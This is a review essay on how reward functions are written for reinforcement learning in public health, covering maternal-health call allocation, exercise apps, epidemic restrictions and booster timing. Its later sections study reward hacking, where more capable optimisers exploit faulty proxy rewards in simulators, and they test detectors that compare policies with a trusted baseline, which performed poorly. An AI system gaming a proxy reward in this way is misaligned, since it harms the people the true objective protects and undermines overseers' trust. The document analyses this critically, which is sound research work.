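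The published tables list 22 questions. If the calls had no effect on any of them, about one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, and two did. Neither would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The third cohort showed no significant difference. Dasgupta and colleagues explain that its members were already listening more, so they had less to gain. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it after seeing the result.

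The survey also introduced a difference between the two randomised groups. The algorithm selected 4,495 women for a call, and the survey excluded those who didn't answer, leaving 3,469. It could not exclude the equivalent women from the control group, because nobody had called them. Women who answer a health worker's call may also be more likely to attend a clinic and collect their pills. In both groups, the survey reached only women who answered the telephone, which reduces this difference but probably doesn't remove it.

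Dasgupta and colleagues treat the birth-weight question as a test of whether a mother knows her baby's weight, but only the answers "2.5" and "more than 2.5", presumably in kilograms, scored a point. A mother who correctly reported 2.3 would have scored nothing. When interviewers asked directly, 99% of each group said they knew the weight. The difference in scores may therefore mean that the women who were called had fewer small babies. That would be a more important finding than better knowledge, but the groups could equally have differed from the start.

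The other answers also don't fit the expected path from advice to knowledge to behaviour. Women who received a call were no better at naming the pill that prevents anaemia, and were hardly more likely to say that they heard the messages regularly. Perhaps the conversation with the health worker did some good directly. In the terms of surrogate theory, the call would then affect health by a route other than listening, and the reward would not include that effect. The algorithm would continue to leave out women who listen every week but badly need to talk to someone.

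Some separate evidence suggests that the messages themselves improve health. In a 2016 randomised trial cited by the 2024 study, mMitra's messages improved mothers' knowledge of infant care and their babies' birth weight. That trial supports running the programme, but it does not show how much a woman benefits when a phone call leads her to listen to a few more seconds of each message.

Randomised trials, though not all of them, therefore give reasonable support to the claim that a well-chosen call leads to more listening. The evidence that extra listening leads to healthier behaviour comes from a few self-reported answers. No trial has yet shown that the algorithm's calls reduce illness or death among mothers or babies. *Decisions and Deployment* goes further, describing the behavioural benefit as confirmed, but it also lists the need to track results beyond listening among the project's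 main lessons.

The damage that an imperfect reward can do is limited because the algorithm only picks names from a list. If it could also write the messages, it could raise its score with songs or gossip that kept a woman listening for 31 seconds but contained no information about her pregnancy.

### Steps, brushing and the burden of messages

Other programmes reward something closer to the healthy behaviour itself. HeartSteps is a mobile app that encourages people to walk. In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) designed an algorithm for a 90-day trial of the app among people with mildly raised blood pressure. Five times a day, the algorithm decides whether to send a suggestion to be active. The reward is the logarithm of the person's step count over the next 30 minutes.

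Walking is good for people with high blood pressure, so a step count needs fewer assumptions as a proxy for health than a listening record does, but the details of the reward still matter. The reward uses the logarithm of the step count, so going from 100 steps to 200 raises it about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The same number of extra steps therefore adds more to the reward when a person had been sitting still than when they were already on a long walk. The reward also counts only steps taken within a 30-minute window, so someone who walks at noon, inside the window, instead of in the evening raises the reward without exercising more that day. Zhao notes that rewards across the field are often short-term behaviours, which may or may not lead to lasting health.

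Frequent messages also wear people out. An earlier HeartSteps study sent suggestions at random to 37 inactive adults for six weeks, and the suggestions had less effect the longer people had been in the study. Liao and colleagues therefore gave the algorithm a running "dosage" score:

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent any suggestion since the last decision

A suggestion's contribution to the dosage halves in just under three days. The algorithm estimates how much a higher dosage will reduce future walking, and it tends to send a suggestion only when the expected gain over the next half hour exceeds that loss. Burden is part of the state, much as alert fatigue is in the heat-alert model, and the reward still consists only of steps.

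Trella, Murphy and colleagues chose differently in their trials of an app that encourages people to brush their teeth. Their reward is a score for brushing minus a term for the burden on the user. An algorithm that maximises only the immediate reward will then withhold some messages, even if it has no model of how people tire of them. But a designer has to decide in advance how much brushing would justify one unwelcome message. If the term is too small, the app sends too many messages, and if it is too large, the app stops sending them, even to people who would have welcomed a reminder.

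Instead of using either method, ARMMAN's deployed system allows each woman only one call, because staff discouraged repeated calls to a woman whose listening had not changed. A fixed limit is easy to explain and no reward can override it, but it rules out a second call even to a woman who would have responded to it.

### Learning the reward from a manager's aims

ARMMAN's reward gives an engaged week the same value for every mother. Staff came to see this as a fault. In interviews reported in *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024), staff explained that the algorithm gave similar priority to mothers at very different risk of complications. ARMMAN scores risk from 0 to 3, with one point each for low education, low income and not owning a phone. A mother who scores 0 usually has other sources of advice.

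Jain and colleagues tried the obvious repair, which is to write a new reward by hand. The reward for low-risk women was 0.3 whether or not they listened, so calling them could not increase it. High-risk women kept the original reward of 0 or 1. In simulation, 388 of the 597 high-risk women then had no chance of ever receiving a call. This followed from the formula, which directed calls to high-risk women but still favoured those among them who respond best, and had no term for spreading the calls around.

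Jain and colleagues proposed inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain a set of decisions. The same idea could in principle recover the weights a government places on health and cost from its past choices. Normally an expert demonstrates good decisions, but nobody can demonstrate the right choice for thousands of women every week. The manager instead looks at a summary of recent calls and gives a general instruction, such as "move calls from risk groups 0 and 1 to groups 2 and 3". A program edits the past records by moving calls from women in the first groups to randomly chosen women in the others. It then searches for the rewards under which the bandit model would have been most likely to make the edited calls. Finally, it simulates the coming weeks and shows what would change to the manager, who can accept the new rewards or revise the instruction.

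The test used records from 2,127 women in Mumbai, with 71 calls a week. Calls moved strongly towards high-risk women, and only seven of the 597 were left with no chance of a call. The even spread came from the random editing, which the learned rewards reproduced.

The experiment measured simulated calls and listening, not health, and ARMMAN had not put the method into use. The changes in listening were small. One instruction moved calls from well-educated women with their own phones to less educated women and those who relied on a relative's phone. Calls to less educated women rose by 25% and their listening by 0.4%, while calls to women without their own phone rose by 54% and their listening by 1%. By far the largest gain, 11%, came from an instruction to favour women who respond most to a call. Favouring need and favouring responsiveness send calls to different women here, so a manager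 who asks for calls to go to the neediest may get less listening overall.

A learned reward is also hard to check by reading it. The Mumbai example has 4,254 numbers, one for each woman in each state. Many different sets of numbers would produce the same calls. For example, adding 5 to both of a woman's rewards leaves her place in the ranking unchanged. The manager therefore can't tell from the numbers what ARMMAN values, and has to judge the reward by the simulated results.

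### Rewards written by a language model

A shorter route is to let a language model write the reward. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, gave Google's Gemini Pro a plain-English instruction, a list of the facts recorded about each mother, and notes on the code. The model wrote several candidate rewards as short programs. One might give 1 point for each week a mother is engaged, or 10 if she is also in a certain age group and has a certain level of schooling. A simulator trained a policy on each candidate, and the language model chose the one whose results best fitted the instruction. That candidate then served as an example for the next round.

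A short program is far easier to read than 4,254 separate numbers, and an official who cannot write code could at least ask what the 10 is for. Behari and colleagues report that the method came close to human-level performance in simulation. To measure this, they wrote their own "true" reward for each instruction, hid it from the language model and scored the finished policies on it. The test therefore shows whether the language model's reward captured what the researchers meant by an instruction, but not whether the instruction was wise or any mother benefited.

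The feedback that guides the language model also has a weakness. It consists of each group's share of all engaged weeks in the simulation, and that share can rise largely because other groups lose weeks. Suppose, with invented figures, that low-income mothers account for 40 of 100 engaged weeks. Under a new reward they account for 42 of 84, because other mothers lose 18 weeks. The low-income share has risen from 40% to 50%, which looks like a clear success for the instruction "prioritise low-income mothers", even though those mothers gained only two weeks in total.

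The number of calls is fixed, so even with better feedback, an instruction that names one group doesn't specify who should lose calls. A manager who types "focus on low-income mothers" has probably not thought about how this will affect very young mothers or those who speak a minority language. The language model will produce a reward anyway, and that reward will determine who loses calls without anyone having discussed it. Zhao warns that fluent systems of this kind can hide disagreement instead of resolving it, and asks developers to record how each stakeholder's statement led to the term in the reward that represents it.

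In *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024), the language model still proposes candidate rewards, but a separate component, the adjudicator, selects among them using a social welfare function, a formula for combining the effects on different groups. The user picks the formula. Suppose one candidate gains 40 engaged weeks among low-income mothers and loses 15 among minority-language speakers, while another gains 20 and loses 2. The first ranks higher if the formula adds up gains and losses (25 against 18), and the second if it protects whichever group does worst. In the paper's experiments, this method selected more effective and balanced rewards than a language model alone.

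The official now has to make the same decision more openly, by choosing a formula, and the formula can only weigh groups that appear in the data. ARMMAN's records include income, education and language, but the charity leaves out caste and religion because they are sensitive. If a new reward moved calls away from women of one caste, neither the language model nor the adjudicator could detect it.

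## Weighing health against the cost of intervention

The mothers in ARMMAN's programme were competing for the same thing, a phone call, whereas epidemic restrictions trade one kind of good for another. Closing schools and workplaces keeps some people out of hospital, but children miss lessons, parents lose income and almost everyone has less company.

Suppose, with invented figures, that policy A leads to 1,000 hospital admissions and 40 units of lost social contact, while policy B leads to 1,400 admissions and 25 units. B saves 15 units of contact but leads to 400 more admissions, or about 27 for each unit saved. B is the better choice only if a unit of contact is worth more than that many admissions. Better epidemiology would make the four figures more accurate, but choosing a policy would still require a judgement about this trade-off.

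Some researchers decide in advance how much weight to give health relative to the cost of intervention, then combine the two into one reward. Others keep the objectives separate, compute a range of policies and let officials choose among them. The first approach is more common. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, Chen and Zilka (2025) draw on a review of 20 studies that applied reinforcement learning to COVID-19. They report that many studies either reward epidemiological outcomes alone or combine several penalties into one number.

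### Net health benefit

Health economists have a standard way of putting health and money into one number. They measure health in years of life adjusted for illness, either as quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) gained or as disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted. They then choose a threshold, λ, which is the most that society will pay for one such year. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* gives the formula in essentially this form:

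net health benefit = health gained − cost / λ

The second term converts money into health. Suppose a restriction saves 60 QALYs and costs £1.5 million. At £30,000 per QALY, the cost is equivalent to 50 QALYs, so the net benefit is 10 QALYs. At £20,000 per QALY, the cost is equivalent to 75 QALYs, so the net benefit is −15 QALYs. The guide gives £20,000 to £30,000 as the range used by NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service in England, so whether this restriction has a positive net benefit depends on which value in that range is used.

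In *Dynamic Health Policies for Controlling the Spread of Emerging Infections*, Yaesoubi and Cohen (2011) turned this calculation into a reward for sequential decisions. In their influenza model, a policy-maker repeatedly decides whether to impose or lift a measure such as social distancing, based on the numbers of susceptible and infected people. A policy-maker who cares only about infections can use the negative of the number of new infections as the reward. One who also cares about resources can use the net monetary benefit, which is the net health benefit multiplied by λ, so both rank policies in the same order. Yaesoubi and Cohen wrote that the choice of reward should reflect the policy-maker's priorities.

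Their later paper, *Identifying Cost-Effective Dynamic Policies to Control Epidemics* (2016), optimised net health benefit directly for a new virus, through decisions about school closure and who should receive scarce vaccine first. Policies that responded to the state of the epidemic could produce a higher net health benefit than a schedule fixed in advance.

Nguyen and Prokopenko (2022), in *A general framework for optimising cost-effectiveness of pandemic response*, show how much depends on λ. They simulated COVID-19 in an Australian town of 2,393 people for 19 weeks. Each week the algorithm chose what share of residents should follow social distancing, capped at 30%, 50% or 70%. They based the cost on an estimate that a full lockdown costs the Australian economy $1.4 billion a week, scaled down to the size of the town.

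Given Australia's population of about 25 million, that is roughly $134,000 for each week of full lockdown in the town. To be worthwhile, a week of lockdown must avert about 13 DALYs if λ is $10,000, but only 1.3 if λ is $100,000. When at most 70% of residents can distance, both learned policies start near that maximum and relax within weeks, but the share distancing ends at about 5% when λ is $10,000 and above 20% when it is $100,000.

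Surveys of what people would pay for a QALY don't narrow λ down much. Nguyen and Prokopenko cite estimates from $36,000 in the UK to $77,000 in Taiwan, and an Australian COVID-19 study that considered values up to $300,000. In *Optimal health and economic impact*, Tildesley (2022) found that the best timing and intensity of restrictions for England depended heavily on the objective.

Nguyen and Prokopenko say that their method removes subjectivity from the choice of interventions, and that the choice between health and the economy is a false one. The first claim is true only of the search. The algorithm doesn't favour short or long lockdowns in advance, but people chose λ and decided that a year of illness should count as heavily as a year lost to death. The second claim has some support, since the adaptive policies averted nearly as many DALYs as permanent distancing at a much lower cost.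 A government that is using a wasteful policy can improve both health and the economy, but once it has a good policy, it has to trade one against the other. In the study's results, a lower threshold saves money but loses more years of life.

### Intensive-care beds against days of lockdown

Converting every harm into money or life years takes a lot of data, and many designers simply pick weights that look reasonable. Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025), in *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19*, did so for England. Every ten days their algorithm chooses one of four levels of restriction, from none to full lockdown, over 300 days from August 2020. The daily reward is

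r = −(beds occupied in intensive care) − κ × C

where C is the cost of the restrictions and κ (kappa) is its weight. For a full lockdown, C is 800 times the number of days the lockdown has lasted. The next level down costs 200 times the number of days, and mild closures cost much less.

The tenth day of a lockdown counts as much as 1,600 occupied beds when κ is 0.2, and as much as 6,400 when κ is 0.8. At 0.2, the lowest weight, the algorithms restricted early and hard, and intensive-care use was lower and total reward higher than under the government's actual decisions. At 0.5 and 0.8, they tended to avoid strict measures, even when that meant more patients in intensive care.

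How the cost grows during a lockdown matters as well as its weight. The daily cost rises in proportion to the number of days since the lockdown began, so the twentieth day has twenty times the cost of the first, and one 20-day lockdown has nearly twice the total cost of two separate 10-day lockdowns. Long restrictions probably do become harder to bear, but a school or a restaurant might well prefer closing once for 20 days to closing, reopening and closing again. This reward pushes the algorithm towards repeated short closures.

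Iannucci and colleagues added a large fixed penalty for any day when intensive care exceeds a crisis level. Their description of the method sets the penalty at 100,000. At κ = 0.8, a lockdown lasting more than about five months would reduce the reward by more than that each day, so the algorithm would score higher by letting hospitals overflow. Zhao's warning about writing prohibitions as penalties applies here. The experiments used a penalty of 1,000,000, which is large enough to prevent this within 300 days.

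The discount factor is a less visible choice. The study tested a simple rule based on bed thresholds and a more flexible algorithm called Q-learning, and set the discount factor γ to 0.95 for both. The threshold rule applies it every day, while Q-learning applies it every ten days. An occupied bed 30 days ahead therefore counts for about 21% as much as one today under the threshold rule, and 86% under Q-learning. Restrictions have an immediate cost but reduce admissions weeks later, so heavy discounting makes them look worse. Q-learning earned more total reward at the two higher weights, which Iannucci and colleagues attribute mainly to its flexibility and faster computation. Some of the gap may exist because the two algorithms optimised different objectives.

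Iannucci and colleagues describe the reward as illustrative and invite policy-makers to replace it. That is fair for a paper about methods, but it limits what the comparison with the government can show. The score uses weights that ministers never saw, so a better score is not evidence that they would have preferred the result.

### The cost of a booster

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Public Health Policy by Digital Twin Microsimulation and Q-learning*, had a narrower problem, which makes the effect of a cost term easier to follow. Their algorithm decides each month whether a person who has had two doses of a COVID-19 vaccine should receive a booster. They trained a neural network on the records of 81,000 patients in Michigan to simulate who would become infected, and used this reward:

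r = −I × (1 + αa)

The variable I is 1 if the person has a severe infection the next month and 0 otherwise, a is 1 if they receive the booster, and α is the harm of a booster relative to a severe infection. Ma and colleagues put α at about 0.04, which is the share of patients who died within 30 days of a booster (0.04%) divided by the share who died within 30 days of a severe infection (1.05%).

| Cost of a booster, α | Learned policy |
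|---|---|
| 0.03 or 0.04 | All adult groups receive it 5–6 months after the second dose |
| 0.05 or 0.1 | Some groups wait until the seventh month, including people aged 50–65 who take no immunosuppressants |
| 50 | Close to no boosters at all |

The recommendations look sensible on the whole, though at α = 0.05 people aged 30–50 who take immunosuppressants wait longer than those who don't, the reverse of what a doctor would expect. The formula is odder than the results, because I multiplies everything, so the penalty for a booster counts only if the person then has a severe infection. If the risk of that is 1 in 1,000, the average penalty for a booster with α = 0.04 is 0.00004, a thousand times less than intended.

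The obvious correction is to penalise every booster, with r = −I − αa, but the penalty of 0.04 is almost certainly too high. It counts every death in the month after a booster, whatever the cause, and ordinary mortality could easily explain a rate of 0.04% a month, or about 0.5% a year. With this penalty, the corrected reward would wrongly recommend boosters for hardly anyone. Only about 1% of patients had a severe infection during the whole 27 months of data, so a booster that prevented every one of them would gain only about 0.01 per person. The published policy looks reasonable partly because its formula almost cancels the exaggerated penalty.

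The reward also has no term for effects on other people. The simulator follows each patient separately, so the reward does not count infections that a booster prevents in the patient's family or workplace.

### A reward for reaching herd immunity

A reward can also take a side in a policy dispute. In 2020 governments disagreed about whether to suppress COVID-19 or to let it spread slowly until enough people were immune. Saeidpour and Rohani (2022), in *Optimal non-pharmaceutical intervention policy for Covid-19 epidemic via neuroevolution algorithm*, studied the second strategy for the UK. Their reward has three terms:

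r = α₁ × (share of the population recovered) − α₂ × (intensive-care patients above capacity) − α₃ × (strength of restrictions)

The first term rewards infections. Because the algorithm adds up the reward every day, the total is also higher if people catch the virus sooner, as long as intensive care does not overflow. The best policy in the study cuts transmission by 33% at the start of March 2020 and by 54% in mid-May, then relaxes gradually until June 2021. It keeps intensive care close to full for much of that time.

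The model has no category for deaths, so everyone who leaves intensive care counts as recovered and adds to the reward. The study assumes that each case initially infects 2.3 others, so herd immunity requires about 57% of the population, or some 37 million people, to have been infected. About 160,000 of them would need intensive care, according to a rough calculation from the paper's other parameters. These admissions lower the reward only if the beds run out.

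Saeidpour and Rohani say that countries that suppressed the virus early did better on both health and the economy. They present their policy as an option for the early part of an epidemic, when no drug or vaccine is expected soon, in places where suppression is not feasible because it is too late or the public will not accept it. These conditions are in the paper's text but not in the formula, so an agency that reused the code after a vaccine arrived would still be rewarding infections.

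The results were highly sensitive to α₃, the weight on restrictions. Above a certain value, the algorithm switched to either suppressing the virus as fast as possible or doing nothing. Saeidpour and Rohani chose a value that gave a policy between prolonged restrictions and suppression. Designers often tune weights this way, but it reverses the usual argument for a reward, because the designer already has a reasonable policy in mind and adjusts the objective until the algorithm produces one.

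### Keeping the objectives apart

In *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning*, Reymond, Hayes and colleagues (2024) call this kind of tuning time-consuming and error-prone. An official who receives only the policy that optimises a single score also cannot see how a slightly different one would have performed on each objective. The researchers propose computing the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one objective without doing worse on another.

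Their study covers Belgium's exit from its first COVID-19 lockdown, from May 2020 onwards. Each week the algorithm sets how much contact to allow at work, at school and in leisure time. Its two objectives are to minimise hospitalisations and lost social contacts. The researchers also limited how often each restriction could change, since people find it hard to follow rules that change every week.

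The method, a Pareto Conditioned Network, trains one neural network to carry out many policies. The user specifies a target outcome, such as a number of hospitalisations and a number of lost contacts, and the network outputs actions intended to produce it. Reymond and colleagues compared the learned policies with 100 policies that each held restrictions at a constant level. For the same loss of contact, the learned policies could prevent more than 20,000 hospitalisations relative to the constant ones. For comparison, the policies that the paper plots in detail each led to around 80,000 hospitalisations. The gains were largest among the less restrictive policies, where the timing of each relaxation matters most. The Pareto front also suggested that the most extreme restrictions might be unnecessary.

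Some policies do better than constant restrictions on one objective without doing worse on the other, so an official can reject constant restrictions as wasteful without deciding how much a contact is worth. This is the best argument for keeping the objectives separate. However, the results come from a simulation, and constant restrictions are a weak comparison because no government planned to keep restrictions constant all summer.

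Chen and Zilka used the same method with three objectives: new infections, deaths and economic impact. They calibrated their simulator on data from 176 countries and let the algorithm set closures, quarantine and vaccination at levels from 0 to 10 over 50 days. When they balanced the three objectives, the algorithm applied moderate measures throughout. When they prioritised stopping infections, it applied strong measures at first and relaxed them as cases fell. When they prioritised the economy, it took no action, and infections and deaths rose unchecked.

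The last policy should not be on the front. The economic term penalises closures and quarantine but not vaccination, so vaccinating as fast as possible with no other measures would have had the same economic score as doing nothing, with fewer infections and deaths. The learned policies tended to raise and lower all three measures together, so the network had probably not learned to adjust vaccination separately. An official reading the published front would conclude that fully protecting the economy means accepting an uncontrolled epidemic, although the study's own assumptions imply a better option.

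Chen and Zilka acknowledge that they did not calibrate the economic term against real costs, and they recommend the framework for comparing policies rather than predicting exact figures. But comparisons also depend on what the objectives include. The measure of lost contacts used for Belgium has a similar limitation if it counts a child's lesson and a drink with a colleague equally. With separate objectives, the designer does not have to weigh hospitalisations against contact, but still has to decide what each objective includes.

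### Policies that no fixed weight can find

A designer could try to trace the front with a single reward by running the algorithm many times with different weights. Nguyen and Prokopenko do this on a small scale with three thresholds. This method can miss parts of the front.

A third policy, C, can be added to the earlier example, with 1,250 admissions and 32 units of lost contact. It has fewer admissions than B and less lost contact than A, so all three are on the front. Each policy's score in the table is its admissions plus a weight times its lost contact, so the lowest score is best.

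| Admissions per unit of contact | A (1,000 and 40) | C (1,250 and 32) | B (1,400 and 25) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,800 | 1,890 | 1,900 | A |
| 25 | 2,000 | 2,050 | 2,025 | A |
| 30 | 2,200 | 2,210 | 2,150 | B |
| 35 | 2,400 | 2,370 | 2,275 | B |

No fixed weight makes C the best policy, because C beats A only if the weight is above about 31 and beats B only if it is below about 21. On a graph of admissions against lost contact, C lies on the worse side of the straight line between A and B. Each fixed weight corresponds to a straight line, so optimising with one can select only policies at the corners of the front, and misses those in a hollow between them.

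An official might reasonably want C. If the hospitals can cope with 1,300 admissions but not 1,400, B is unacceptable, and C reduces contact less than A. A fixed weight cannot represent that preference because it counts the 1,301st admission the same as any other. A designer could write the limit into the reward or impose it as a constraint, but only if they knew it before training.

One counterargument is that choosing at random between A and B, with a 47% chance of A, is better on average than C, with about 1,213 admissions and 32 units of lost contact. The average may be what matters for a decision that recurs many times, such as whether to issue a heat alert in hundreds of counties. But a country facing one epidemic gets either A or B, and few ministers would want to explain that they had chosen between them at random.

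The example also shows that a small change in a weight can switch the policy abruptly. Between 26 and 27 admissions per unit, the best choice changes from A to B without passing through any intermediate policy. The sudden switch to extremes that Saeidpour and Rohani saw may have a similar cause, although their paper does not test this. Pareto Conditioned Networks avoid the problem in principle because, as Reymond and colleagues note, the method requires no assumptions about the shape of the Pareto front.

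### Who chooses the point on the front

A front offers several policies, but a government can follow only one at a time. Whoever picks A over B has decided that a unit of contact is worth less than 27 admissions, even if they never see that figure. The front lets them see the consequences before they decide. This helps because many people could say which of three described outcomes they would accept, though few could say in advance how many admissions a month of schooling is worth.

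Choosing afterwards also has drawbacks. A minister may spend £200,000 to save a year of life in one crisis and refuse to spend £10,000 in the next. With a published threshold, outsiders can spot such inconsistency and check the decision. A front with three or four objectives is also hard to read, and the analyst who selects a few policies to present strongly influences the result.

The two approaches can be combined. *Improving policy design and epidemic response using integrated models of economic choice* first estimates how much infection each size of cash payment to the public would prevent and how much it would cost. Policy-makers see both curves before they set the weight, and the model then finds the payment that maximises benefit minus weighted cost. This works well for a single payment level because the options fit on a graph. Officials would have to judge a policy that responds weekly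 to an epidemic from simulated outcomes, because its options are too complex to graph this way.

### Reading the weights from past policy

Another possibility is to work backwards from the many such choices governments have already made. Trott and colleagues attempted this for COVID-19, inferring the weights in a measure of social welfare from the policies of US states. Their approach resembles the inverse reinforcement learning that Jain and colleagues tested on ARMMAN's calls, but it uses governments' actual decisions rather than an edited record of what a manager wanted.

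Inferring the weights is attractive because nobody has to invent them or persuade a governor to state them. The weights can also differ between states, as voters' priorities presumably do.

The inference assumes, however, that each government knew roughly what its options would lead to and chose the one it preferred. If a state chose policy A over policy B, the figures above imply that it valued a unit of contact at less than 27 admissions. But suppose its advisers had wrongly forecast 2,200 admissions under B. On that forecast, B would have saved 15 units of contact but led to 1,200 more admissions than A, so A was the better choice for anyone who valued a unit at less than 80 admissions. The state might have valued a unit at 60 admissions, and would then have chosen B if the forecast had been right. An analyst who relied on the true figures would mistake the forecasting error for a low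 regard for social contact, and an algorithm trained on the inferred weight would undervalue contact in the next epidemic.

Forecasts in early 2020 were poor, and governments also acted late, copied their neighbours and responded to lobbying. Past policy therefore reflects error and pressure as well as values, and the record of decisions alone cannot separate them. It could still be useful to ask officials about the inferred weights. For example, a governor who learns that last year's restrictions imply a value of 27 admissions per unit of contact can say whether the state intended that value.

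## Restraining the optimiser when the reward is imperfect

Every reward described so far has faults, and better data would remove only some of them. As well as repairing its reward, an agency can limit the damage from any remaining faults by keeping the learned policy close to a base policy that people already trust. The base policy might be a weather office's existing practice or a clinic's usual dosing rule.

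Agencies adopt a proxy because they have seen it track the true objective under existing practice. For example, fewer admissions may well have meant less illness in summers when forecasters issued alerts in the usual way. An optimiser searches among policies that nobody has tried, so it soon reaches situations where nobody knows whether the proxy still tracks the true objective.

Researchers have tested this idea mainly in simulators, where they can define a "true" reward, hide it from the algorithm and calculate it afterwards.

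### A simulated town

The main epidemic simulator, PandemicSimulator, comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020). It models a town of 1,000 people, with homes, schools, shops, hair salons and a hospital that can take 10 critically ill patients. People move between these places hour by hour, infect one another when they meet, and sometimes ignore the rules.

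The algorithm acts as the government. It can raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions, on a scale from stage 0 (none) to stage 4 (the strictest). It never sees who is infected. It sees hospital numbers and the results of imperfect tests, which lag behind the epidemic and understate it. Apart from a small penalty for changing stage, the original daily reward is

r = −0.4 × max( (n − C) / C, 0 ) − 0.1 × (stage / 4)^1.5

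where n is the number of critically ill people and C is the hospital's capacity. With 10 places, an eleventh critical patient costs 0.04 and a day at stage 4 costs 0.1. A day of the strictest restrictions is therefore worth as much as 2.5 patients above capacity. Patients within capacity cost nothing, and deaths don't appear in the formula at all. Kompella and colleagues call their scale for restrictions arbitrary and expect real policy-makers to replace it with actual economic costs.

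In 30 simulated epidemics, the learned policy did better on every measure than the best hand-written rule. That rule imposed stage 4 for 30 days once 10 people were infected, then relaxed by one stage every 10 days. The learned policy also worked in a simulated town of 10,000. No real community had used it when the paper appeared.

### More capable optimisers, worse results

In 2022, Pan and colleagues used this simulator to test what happens under a faulty reward as the optimiser improves. They also used a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, the algorithm sets the patient's insulin dose based on the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses.

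They varied capability mainly by changing the number of parameters in the neural network, by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand depending on the simulator. The table shows the three faulty rewards that concern health.

| Simulator | Proxy reward | True reward | Effect of larger networks on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | Health, economic and political cost | No fall |
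| Epidemic | Leaves out political cost | Health, economic and political cost | Sudden fall at a certain size |
| Diabetes | Patient's health risk | Expected cost of treatment | Fall, with no sudden shift |

The reward that gives health too little weight did no damage here, though an official would probably worry about it most. This result comes from one choice of weight in one simulator, which is too little evidence to conclude that such errors are safe.

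When the proxy left out political cost, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, before the infection had spread far. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which the proxy rewarded. But the policy imposed strict rules while the public could see few signs of illness, which Pan and colleagues argue could provoke unrest. The larger network therefore scored worse on the true reward, which included a political cost for this.

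Many health officials would prefer the larger network's policy because it put fewer people in intensive care with lighter restrictions on average. Whether it counts as reward hacking depends on the political cost term in the reward, and researchers chose both that term and its weight. A real government might well agree with their choice, since early restrictions achieve little if people refuse to follow them. But that harm would come through people's behaviour, so the simulator should show it as more infections.

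The diabetes result is just as debatable. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low glucose but used more insulin and made treatment more expensive overall. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units. They took the point of view of a patient who struggles to afford insulin, but a doctor might reasonably call the same policy an improvement.

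The same thing happened in a traffic simulator, where the fault is obvious, so the general finding does not depend on these two cases. A proxy for average speed led larger neural networks to stop a car on a slip road indefinitely so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down.

Other kinds of capability had similar effects. More testing in the simulated town gave the algorithm better information, but its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell slightly. An agency that improved its surveillance or bought a better algorithm could therefore get worse results from a reward that had seemed harmless. A sudden fall like the one in the simulated epidemic would come with little warning. The networks were small even for 2022, and the one used as the trusted epidemic policy had two layers of 16 units.

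In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the proxy and true rewards remained strongly correlated even while the policy's true reward was falling.

They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted one. They tested three detectors on 13 epidemic policies, six of them bad. The detectors had a 45%, 60% and 88% chance of rating a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random good one, where guessing would give 50%. The best detector scored only 57% on one of the traffic tasks. How far a policy's actions differ from trusted ones is evidently an unreliable sign that the policy is bad.

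### Defining reward hacking by comparison with existing practice

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Even when r is high, a policy optimised for the proxy can earn less true reward than the base policy, which the paper defines as reward hacking.

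This definition of reward hacking is stricter than saying that the proxy improves while the true objective gets worse, because it fixes existing practice as the point of comparison. If existing practice is poor, a policy can exploit a flaw in the proxy and still not count as reward hacking, as long as it does better than that practice on the true objective.

The definition leads to a guarantee. It uses the share of time that a policy spends in each situation taking each action, which the literature calls the occupancy measure and writes as μ. The distance between a new policy and the base policy is the chi-squared divergence:

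χ² = Σ (μ_new − μ_base)² / μ_base

The sum runs over all combinations of situation and action. Dividing by μ_base makes it expensive to spend time in situations that are rare under the base policy. The guarantee is then

true gain ≥ (1 / r) × [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) ]

Each gain is the change in average reward relative to the base policy, divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. The formula applies only if every combination of situation and action that occurs under the new policy also occurs under the base policy.

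The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². A new policy can raise that mean only by spending more time where the remainder is high, and the square root in the formula is the largest increase possible. Any further gain in the proxy must come from an increase in the true reward.

Suppose a government's usual policy imposes light restrictions in 50% of weeks, moderate ones in 49% and strict ones in 1%, and that r is 0.8 (all figures here are invented). Two new policies each take 10% of all weeks out of light restrictions and are otherwise like the usual one. Each raises the proxy by 0.15 standard deviations.

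| | Weeks move to moderate | Weeks move to strict |
|---|---|---|
| χ² | 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04 | 0.02 + 1.00 = 1.02 |
| Most that the remainder could add, √(0.36 × χ²) | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Smallest possible true gain | +0.04 | −0.57 |

Moving weeks to moderate restrictions is certain to help, if only slightly. The government has seen strict restrictions in only one week out of a hundred, so moving weeks to strict restrictions might help much more but could also do serious harm.

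### Penalising unfamiliar situations

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the guarantee into a training method by subtracting a penalty from the proxy return:

maximise J(π) − λ √χ², with λ = σ √(1 − r²)

J(π) is the proxy return and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. With a perfect proxy, r is 1 and the penalty disappears. The algorithm cannot calculate χ² directly in a large simulator, so it trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's and estimates χ² from that network's output.

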